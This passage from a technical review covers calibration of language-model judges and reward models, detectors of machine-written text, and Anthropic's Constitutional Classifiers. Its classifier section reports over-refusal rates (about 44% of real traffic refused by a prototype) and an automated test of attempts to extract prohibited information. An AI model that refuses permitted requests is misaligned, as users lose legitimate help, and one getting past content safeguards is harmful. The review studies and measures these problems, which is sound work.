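Language-model judges are often overconfident even without such a shift. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on JudgeBench, where a judge picks the correct one of two answers to a hard question. They measured confidence in three ways: asking the judge to state it, counting how many of ten repeated verdicts agreed, and reading the probabilities the model assigned to the option letters. GPT-4o was poorly calibrated by all three methods, with errors of 39, 47 and 45 percentage points respectively. Qwen3-235B had the lowest calibration error for stated confidence, 11.8 points. DeepSeek-R1 had a slightly higher error, 12.1 points, but a better Brier score, 0.13 compared with 0.16.

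Six of the 14 models scored below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, and one scored only 20%, so the scoring was probably stricter than plain accuracy. For instance, it may have required the correct verdict with the options shown in both orders. If so, part of the measured overconfidence comes from comparing confidence in one verdict with accuracy over two. Other results on JudgeBench show smaller calibration errors. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) found an error of 14.5 points for the stated confidence of a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge, while Tian and colleagues report 47.4 points for a Llama of that size.

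Small judge models can give worse probability estimates than a constant guess of 0.5. Afrin and Shihab asked eight open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters for the probability that an answer was correct, on eight kinds of task from arithmetic to summarisation. The average Brier score in their main experiment, where lower is better, was 0.414, compared with 0.25 for answering 0.5 every time.

### Probes and small sets of labels

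Radharapu and colleagues estimate confidence from a judge's hidden states instead of its words. They take the hidden state at the last token of the judgment and fit a linear formula, called a probe, that predicts whether the verdict is right. The training minimises the Brier score and leaves the judge unchanged. The table compares the probe's calibration error with that of two other methods for two of the judges. They trained the probes on PPE, a collection of answers for testing reward models, but not on the other two test sets.

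| Test set | Judge | Stated confidence | Agreement of ten verdicts | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, questions with known answers | Llama 70B | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| | Qwen 32B | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| JudgeBench | Llama 70B | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| | Qwen 32B | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| RewardBench | Llama 70B | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| | Qwen 32B | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probe takes about a tenth as much compute as sampling ten verdicts. It worked well on JudgeBench, but on RewardBench it had a higher calibration error than stated confidence did for all eight judges in the study. RewardBench is easier, and a judge whose stated confidence is always near 100% is well calibrated wherever it is nearly always right. The probe had learned from harder comparisons, and its estimates were too low.

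The other common remedy corrects the scores after the fact with a few labelled examples. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by one number, T. With T = 2, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75. Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b:

corrected score = σ(a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b)

If a is positive, the correction keeps the order of the scores and changes only the probabilities.

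Afrin and Shihab tested how well such corrections carry over from one task to another, using 13 judges and 1,176 combinations of judge, answer-writing model and pair of tasks. Platt scaling fitted on one task did harm on another in 34% of cases, while temperature scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new task did harm in 9%. Temperature scaling also fits fewer numbers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the new labels, but the method is attractive because 16 labels are easy to collect.

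*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) fits one probability to the verdicts of a whole panel of judges. With 38 judges on JudgeBench, the log loss fell from 0.567 with 20 labels to 0.018 with 30. The full panel had a log loss of 0.016, slightly better than the 0.019 of its five most accurate members. In principle, even a judge that is right 30% of the time can help, because its reversed verdicts are right 70% of the time.

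The figures are too good to rely on. Rescaling a single combined score raised accuracy from 74% to 99.9%. Some of the correction methods that Li rejects as overfitted reached the lowest loss the set-up allowed on held-out pairs, where an overfitted method should do badly. The most likely explanation is that nearly all the labels were the same, perhaps because the better answer was always coded as 1. A constant guess close to 1 would then do as well as the panel.

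Afrin and Shihab prove that a correction can fail even when the generator's success rate stays the same, so developers can't safely rely on a stable rate instead of collecting new labels. Suppose a judge scores half of the answers 0.25 and the other half 0.75, and is perfectly calibrated on one task. On a second task, the low-scored answers are right 75% of the time and the high-scored ones 25% of the time. Both tasks have the same scores and a 50% success rate, but the calibration error is 0 on the first and 0.5 on the second. They also prove that without further assumptions, no method can guarantee calibration on a new task from unlabelled answers alone.

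### A reward compared with the answer key at every step

A policy in training keeps producing new answers of this kind, so Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, logged whether each answer was correct while the reward trained the policy. The reward had no access to the answer key. Agnihotri and Kapoor work at FuturixAI and tested their company's evaluator.

The evaluator, called a "decision model", is built on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. It takes as input a problem, an answer, and the question of whether the final answer is correct, with the options "correct" and "incorrect". It passes its last hidden state to a trained output layer, which returns a probability for each option instead of a written verdict.

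1. The decision model answers the question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and Agnihotri and Kapoor average the two probabilities of "correct" to cancel any preference for position.
2. Platt scaling corrects the average. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted a and b on 1,024 labelled answers to mathematics problems from PPE, written by Gemma, Llama, GPT and Claude models, and then froze them.
3. The corrected probability becomes the reward.

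The fit gave a = 1.036 and b = −0.556. Since a is close to 1, the scores were mainly too high by a constant amount on the log-odds scale. The correction lowers an average score of 0.9 to 0.85 and an average of 0.5 to 0.36.

The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, trained for 100 steps on fairly hard competition problems. At each step it wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems, for a total of 25,600 answers. The training method, a version of GRPO, makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average for the eight answers to the same problem.

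Agnihotri and Kapoor repeated the training with other rewards. One used the same Qwen backbone, prompt, averaging and Platt scaling, but was computed in the ordinary way, from the model's next-token probabilities for the option letters. Another was a coin flip, which is an important control because other researchers have found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even with random rewards. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 after training and how well the two learned rewards performed on the answers generated during training.

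| Reward | MATH-500 accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | – | – |
| Coin flip | 72.8% | – | – |
| Qwen backbone, ordinary readout | 75.5% | 0.141 | 0.106 |
| Decision model | 76.8% | 0.074 | 0.077 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | – | – |

The coin flip added 0.65 points, which is within the noise, so the reward caused most of the improvement. The decision model trained the policy about as well as the answer key did. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between them was −1.75 to +1.50 points.

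Its average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps. The ordinary readout's average reward was 9 to 13 points below. Neither reward showed the drift toward false positives seen in the self-rewarding loop.

The lower calibration error did not clearly produce a better policy. The decision model led the ordinary readout by 1.3 points, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to +3.1. One reason is that the eight answers were all right or all wrong in 57% of the groups, so better ranking could not help in those groups. Another is that the training method subtracts the group average, which cancels any error that all eight answers share. A reward that underrates every answer by 0.1 therefore trains the policy exactly as well as one that doesn't. Calibration would matter more for a method that compares rewards across problems, or for a developer who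 uses the scores to filter data.

Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a new output layer on the unmodified Qwen backbone, and its Brier score on PPE improved from 0.217 to 0.198. The decision model scored about 0.178 on the same test, so roughly half of its advantage comes from how further training changed its hidden states rather than from the output layer.

### Too generous on hard problems

In a second experiment, the policy trained for 50 steps on the 1,758 problems it had initially solved in at most three of eight attempts. The decision model still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.89, but it assigned them an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, and only 17% were. The calibration error was 0.11, equal to the difference between these two figures, so nearly all of it came from general overestimation.

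Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this to the mixed difficulty of the answers used for the Platt fit. The numbers support their explanation, since 36% of those answers were correct. If the success rate falls from 36% to 17% and nothing else changes, the odds of being correct fall by a factor of 2.7, and an answer with a corrected score of 0.5 is right only 27% of the time. The same mechanism could explain why the reward was too cautious on the full training set, where the policy was probably right much more often than 36% of the time. The earlier example of two generators showed the same effect of a changed success rate.

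Despite its overestimates, rewarding the policy with the decision model raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 72.2% to 74.1%. Rewarding it with the answer key raised accuracy to 75.3%, but each method was run only once, so the difference between them may be due to chance.

In this experiment, the reward also included partial credit for the share of steps before the first mistake, as estimated by the decision model. Correct answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller difference than with the answer key, which gives 1 and 0. If a probability above 0.5 counts as acceptance, the decision model accepted 65% of the correct answers and 9% to 10% of the wrong ones, and a little under 60% of the accepted answers were correct. The false-positive rate did not rise during training.

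Partial credit was more useful when combined with the answer key. When all eight answers in a group are wrong, scoring by the answer key alone gives them all 0, and the policy learns nothing from them. One run gave 1 to correct answers and partial credit to wrong ones, and all eight answers were wrong in 42% to 51% of its groups. This run reached 75.7% on MATH-500, the highest of the three, but its lead over the answer key alone is also within the noise.

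Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting the two numbers on about 100 labelled answers to hard problems. They tested this on fixed sets of answers in other subjects, but not during training. On programming problems, the fit from mathematics left a calibration error of 0.142, and refitting on 100 programming labels lowered it to 0.090. Before any correction, programs that the decision model scored above 0.9 were correct only 74% of the time, probably because it reads code without running it. For the ordinary readout, the fit from mathematics increased the calibration error on all four other subjects, in one case from 0.199 to 0.300, consistent with the harm Afrin and Shihab found.

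How far the main result extends is uncertain because it rests on one small policy, one training run per reward and a subject with checkable answers. The evaluator was about 15 times as large as the policy, so a strong model may simply have been teaching a weak one. Both are Qwen models, and no run used a policy from another family. Training stopped while accuracy was still rising, whereas the collapse Rentschler and Roberts observed came long after accuracy had levelled off.

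Without an answer key, a developer would have to label a sample of the policy's current answers from time to time. With 100 labels, a success rate of 17% has a standard error of 3.8 percentage points, so the developer would probably have noticed the 11-point overestimate on the hard problems. They could easily have missed a 5-point gap, like the one on the full training set.

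## Classifiers trained to detect machine-written text and harmful content

Authorship is a cue that may stop working for a reward model or a judge, but it is the label that a detector of machine-written text is trained to predict. OpenAI released such a detector in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (OpenAI, 2023) describes it as a language model fine-tuned on pairs of texts on the same topic, one written by a person and one by a model. The human texts came from sources such as pretraining data and answers that people wrote for InstructGPT. OpenAI split each of these human texts into a prompt and a response, then had several language models, some from other organisations, respond to the same prompts.

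On a set of difficult English texts, OpenAI's classifier flagged 26% of the machine-written ones and 9% of the human ones. A flag therefore multiplied the odds that a machine had written the text by only about 2.9. OpenAI warned that the classifier was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, and that it was sometimes extremely confident but wrong on text unlike its training data. Any detector can only guess who wrote some texts, such as a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, because they are the same whoever writes them. OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

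### Matched texts and retraining on false alarms

If a language model is just asked for thousands of reviews, its reviews will differ from human ones in subject, length and polish. A classifier can then use those differences to separate the two groups without learning much about how models write. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe how their company, Pangram Labs, tries to prevent this.

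1. They collect about 28 million human texts from 2021 or earlier, when machine-written text was still rare, and set 4 million aside for testing.
2. For each text in a starting sample, a language model writes a counterpart on the same subject and of similar length.
3. They train a classifier to tell the human texts from the counterparts.
4. They run it on the rest of the human texts and collect those it wrongly flags as machine-written.
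5. A language model writes counterparts to these texts too. Emi and Spero add both to the training data, retrain, and repeat steps 4 and 5 until the classifier stops improving.

For a restaurant review, the prompt gives the restaurant's name, the number of stars and the length. For an essay, the model first suggests a title for the human essay, then writes its own under that title. Some prompts also include the opening sentences of the human text, which pushes the model towards the writer's style. Emi and Spero remove giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay", because otherwise the classifier would rely only on those.

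Suppose that without matching, 60% of the machine-written reviews but only 10% of the human ones run to more than 150 words. A classifier trained with log loss on equal numbers of both, and with no other clue, would give a long review an 86% chance (0.6/0.7) of being machine-written. If matching makes long reviews equally common in both groups, that probability falls to 50% and length no longer helps identify the source. Matching the reviews by subject removes that clue too. The classifier then has to rely on how models phrase things and which points they make.

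Most pairs are so easy that the classifier soon learns nothing from them. In Emi and Spero's trials, accuracy stayed below about 98% even with a million randomly chosen examples. The hard cases are human-written texts that the classifier wrongly flags, such as formulaic product reviews. If only those were added, the classifier could learn a new shortcut, that all formulaic reviews are human. Their machine-written counterparts prevent this by supplying formulaic reviews with the opposite label.

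Retraining lowered the false-positive rate (the share of human texts flagged as machine-written) from 2.29% to 0.02%, by the company's own measurement. The procedure searches only for human texts that the classifier flags, not for machine-written texts that it misses, so it should reduce false positives more reliably than misses.

### False alarms and misses in independent tests

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested the commercial detectors Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. They used 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and had four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, write a version of each. In the table, the first figure is the share of human texts the detector flagged as machine-written. The second is the share of machine-written texts it missed, for the model whose texts it missed most often.

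| Type of text | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 0.5% / 0.5% | 2.4% / 5.0% | 1.7% / 1.6% |
| Restaurant reviews | 0.8% / 2.0% | 1.0% / 7.0% | 2.2% / 4.5% |
| Blogs | 0.0% / 1.0% | 0.5% / 4.5% | 0.0% / 2.1% |
| News | 0.1% / 0.3% | 1.0% / 1.7% | 0.3% / 1.0% |
| Novel excerpts | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.5% / 3.2% | 0.3% / 0.6% |
| Résumés | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.1% / 0.0% |

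Short texts were the hardest to classify. The product reviews averaged about 80 words and the novel excerpts about 1,000. Pangram still did well on passages under 50 words, but Jabarian and Imas consider the other two detectors unsuitable for passages that short. An open classifier trained on output from GPT-2, a model from 2019, flagged between 31% and 78% of the human texts as machine-written, depending on the type of text.

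These figures somewhat overstate how well the detectors perform, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector and type of text after seeing the results. Pangram's thresholds ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novel excerpts, and users could not know these values in advance. However, they report that Pangram still performed well on medium and long passages with thresholds fixed beforehand.

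Epoch AI, a research institute, tested the June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, using each detector's default verdict. The test included 495 human passages of about 500 words and texts by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. Of 297 texts the models wrote from a short prompt, Pangram missed none, GPTZero missed two and Originality.ai missed one. All three detectors miss more machine-written text when someone tries to disguise it.

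A detector that wrongly flags 0.6% of human-written passages would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample of 495, so measuring very low false-alarm rates takes larger samples. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period. It was weaker outside English, where it missed 29% of machine-written texts and an open detector missed 64%. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that some other detectors wrongly flagged every human text in the test.

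Nearly all such tests use human writing from before ChatGPT, because its authorship is certain. But people's writing changes too. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) simulated the problem by training detectors on human texts from 2010 or earlier and testing them on human texts from the following decade. The detectors mistook human writing for machine-written text more often as the writing got newer. A detector that rarely flags old abstracts or novels may therefore flag more of what people write today. This is hard to check because recent texts that are certainly human are hard to collect.

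Comparing detectors gives a rough idea of their errors when authorship is unknown. In 2025, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* compared GPTZero with an older version of Pangram on 1,000 articles, 500 that Pangram had labelled as machine-written and 500 that it had labelled as human. The detectors disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram had flagged as machine-written. At least one detector was wrong about each of the 118, but the comparison can't show which.

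### How many flagged essays are human

Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false accusations if most writers are honest. Suppose a university receives 10,000 essays, 500 of them machine-written, and its detector catches 90% of those 500.

| | False-positive rate 9% | False-positive rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written essays flagged | 450 | 450 |
| Human essays flagged | 855 | 95 |
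| Human share of flagged essays | 66% | 17% |

With a false-positive rate of 1%, about one in six flagged essays is human-written. OpenAI's classifier would have done much worse than the 9% column suggests, because it caught only 26% of machine-written texts. It would have flagged 130 machine-written essays and 855 human-written ones, so 87% of the flagged essays would have been human-written. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 5,000, the university would wrongly flag about two essays.

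As in the earlier example of two generators, the result also depends on the mix of human and machine-written text. If half of the essays were machine-written, only 1.1% of the flagged essays would be human-written at a false-positive rate of 1%.

University applicants often submit several essays, and each one could be wrongly flagged. If a detector flags 1% of human-written essays and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one essay from 3.9% of honest applicants who submit four. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that the false-positive rate was higher per applicant than per essay. It also found that Pangram and GPTZero seldom labelled human essays "AI", but that their false-positive rates rose when "mixed" labels also counted as flags. For GPTZero, counting "mixed" labels and accepting low-confidence verdicts together raised the rate about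 tenfold.

### Detectors and models released later

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) measured how a detector is affected when new models replace old ones in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They took 4,000 abstracts that a scientific journal had published before ChatGPT. They had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026, reduce each abstract to its key points and expand these into a new abstract. They then trained small classifiers to tell the rewrites from the originals and set every threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts.

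| Rewrites in the training data | Share of the tested version's rewrites caught |
|---|---|
| The tested version's own | 99.9% (median) |
| Its own and those of the company's earlier versions | 99.3% (median) |
| Only those of the company's earlier versions | At least 85% for 18 of 20 versions, 26.6% for GPT-5, 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer |
| Only GPT-4's | At most 0.6% for every OpenAI version from GPT-5 onwards |

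Detection held up across most releases and collapsed at two, GPT-5 and Meta's Muse-Glimmer, rather than declining steadily over time. It also didn't depend mainly on which company made the model. A detector trained on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3, while one trained on GPT-4 caught 0.2% of those by GPT-5.4. Detectors trained on the three newest OpenAI versions also failed on the older model, catching at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites.

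To look for an explanation, Nakajima and Mizuno compared how often each version used each word. If P and Q are the word frequencies of two versions and M is their average, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

The divergence between two versions' word frequencies, calculated with base-2 logarithms, is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the versions have no words in common. A detector trained on one version tended to do worse on another when the divergence between them was larger (rank correlation −0.85). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were also the two versions whose vocabulary differed most from their closest predecessors'. This doesn't prove that vocabulary caused the failures, but developers can use the divergence as a warning sign, and they need only a sample of the new model's rewrites to calculate it.

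*LLMTrace* (2025) also suggests that text from newer models is not inherently harder to detect. Its detectors did no worse on newer models than on older ones, and one did better. This is probably because their training data contained more text from models like the newer ones.

Nakajima and Mizuno tried two ways of covering every version at once, and both had drawbacks. When they ran all 23 specialised detectors and flagged an abstract if any detector did, they caught at least 98.6% of every version's rewrites on average but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. If the detectors' errors had been independent, that figure would have been 1 − 0.99²³, or about 21%. A single detector trained on a mixture of all versions flagged 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, even though its training data included rewrites from that version. Training it on all the rewrites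 instead of one per paper did not help.

Pangram's version 3.3.2 flagged 1 of 5,000 human abstracts. It missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's, and miss rates showed no clear relation to the models' release dates. Epoch AI used the same version and found no misses among texts written from short prompts. The results probably differ because a rewritten abstract keeps a person's content and technical terms, which leaves the model fewer choices. The abstracts were also shorter than Epoch AI's passages. A detector that catches essays a model wrote from scratch may therefore miss many texts that a model has rewritten.

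Leading general models can now detect machine-written text without special training. On public test sets, Desai and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon, given only a prompt, caught 97% of fully machine-written texts, the same share as the specialized detector Pangram 4.1. Gemini flagged 1 of 9,687 human texts, and Pangram flagged none. One of the researchers works for Pangram. This ability is recent. In a smaller sample, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, correctly judged who had written the prose 55% of the time, little better than guessing, compared with 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

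The general models' training data may have included some of the public test texts, so Desai and colleagues also tried newer ones. On 200 stories published or generated after the models' training data ended, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. On 1,000 news articles published after the models' release, the models' labels matched Pangram's in 93% to 98% of cases. Nobody knows whether people or machines wrote those articles, so the models and Pangram could have made some of the same mistakes.

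### Training data written from rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers judge a text by its content, regardless of who wrote it. They check users' prompts to a language model and the model's replies, and block those with prohibited content. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained them on examples generated from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. Its rules on chemical weapons, for instance, permit explanations of high-school chemistry but not content about acquiring restricted chemicals.

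1. A language model trained to be helpful, without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, writes prompts for every category.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless replies to them.
3. A second model removes any refusals that slipped in.
4. Translation, paraphrase and other changes produce more versions with the same meaning.
5. The researchers add harmless prompts and replies collected from contractors, then fine-tune Claude models on the result.

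The labels come from the rules, so people don't have to label each example. When the rules change, the developer can generate new training data from the revised list.

The permitted categories serve the same purpose as Pangram's counterparts. If all the chemistry in the training data were harmful and all the harmless text were about cooking or travel, the classifier could lower its loss by flagging chemistry in general, which would block students' homework questions. Harmless chemistry examples make the subject a poor predictor of the label. Using the same model to write both harmful and harmless text also matters, because if people had written all the harmless examples, the classifier could learn to detect machine-written text instead of dangerous content.

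The classifier for replies scores every token, so the system can stop a reply before it is complete. Like the verifier of Cobbe and colleagues, it learns these scores from labels for whole texts. The harmless opening of a harmful reply therefore counts as harmful in training, which could encourage false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in the successor by averaging scores over neighbouring tokens and giving more weight to the most suspicious ones.

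| System | Effect on real Claude traffic | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | About 44% refused | Not reported |
| Improved version, same rules | About 1.7% wrongly refused | Not reported |
| Improved version, chemical-weapons rules | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points | 23.7% on top of the guarded model |
| 2026 successor | 0.05% flagged | One fortieth of an intermediate design |

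We can't credit the large drop after the prototype to harmless examples alone, because Sharma and colleagues not only greatly expanded the permitted categories but also changed the thresholds and varied the training text more. Another of their experiments does indicate that listing permitted categories limits unnecessary refusals. The increase of 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, was larger for questions about chemistry. In an automated test, the improved version blocked 95% of attempts to obtain prohibited information, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers.

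The successor saves computation by checking traffic in two stages. In one version, a small classifier that used a third as much computation as the main one checked every conversation and passed on about 10%. Together, the two stages used about 0.33 + 0.1 = 0.43 times as much computation as running the main classifier on everything. The system flags a conversation only if both stages do, so the small classifier can raise many false alarms without users noticing. In the final system, the first stage is a probe that reads the guarded model's hidden states. These are already available, so the probe adds almost no computation.

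The fortyfold reduction in compute is relative to a design that used about 50% more than the first generation, so the reduction from the first generation is closer to 27-fold. The refusal rates are also hard to compare directly, because the successor covers a wider range of weapons and its 0.05% may include requests it was right to flag. All of these figures come from Anthropic, whereas outside researchers have tested the authorship detectors.

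### What a new generator changes

When a new model replaces an old one, an authorship detector has to learn the new model's patterns from fresh examples, because the correct estimate for the same text can change. Suppose a phrase appears in 3% of the old model's texts and 0.1% of human texts. If both sources are equally common, a text with that phrase has a 97% chance of being machine-written. If the new model uses the phrase as rarely as people do, the chance falls to 50%. The new model's writing may also have fewer patterns that distinguish it from human writing.

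Instructions for making a weapon are harmful whichever model writes them. For a harmful-content classifier, a new generator mainly changes the wording of the input, so the problem is closer to the covariate shift described earlier. Training on translations and paraphrases prepares the classifier for some of this variation. However, a more capable model could also write kinds of harmful content that the training examples don't cover, and new content rules change which labels are correct.

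There is little direct evidence on how well content classifiers work on text from new generators. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers that guarded different Claude models. They judged that the difference in models barely affected the comparison, but did not test this separately. Their probe has to be refitted for each new model because its input is that model's hidden states. A direct test would apply one fixed, text-based classifier to answers from several generations of models, from more than one company. The models would all answer the same prompts, and the false-positive rate would be held equal across them.
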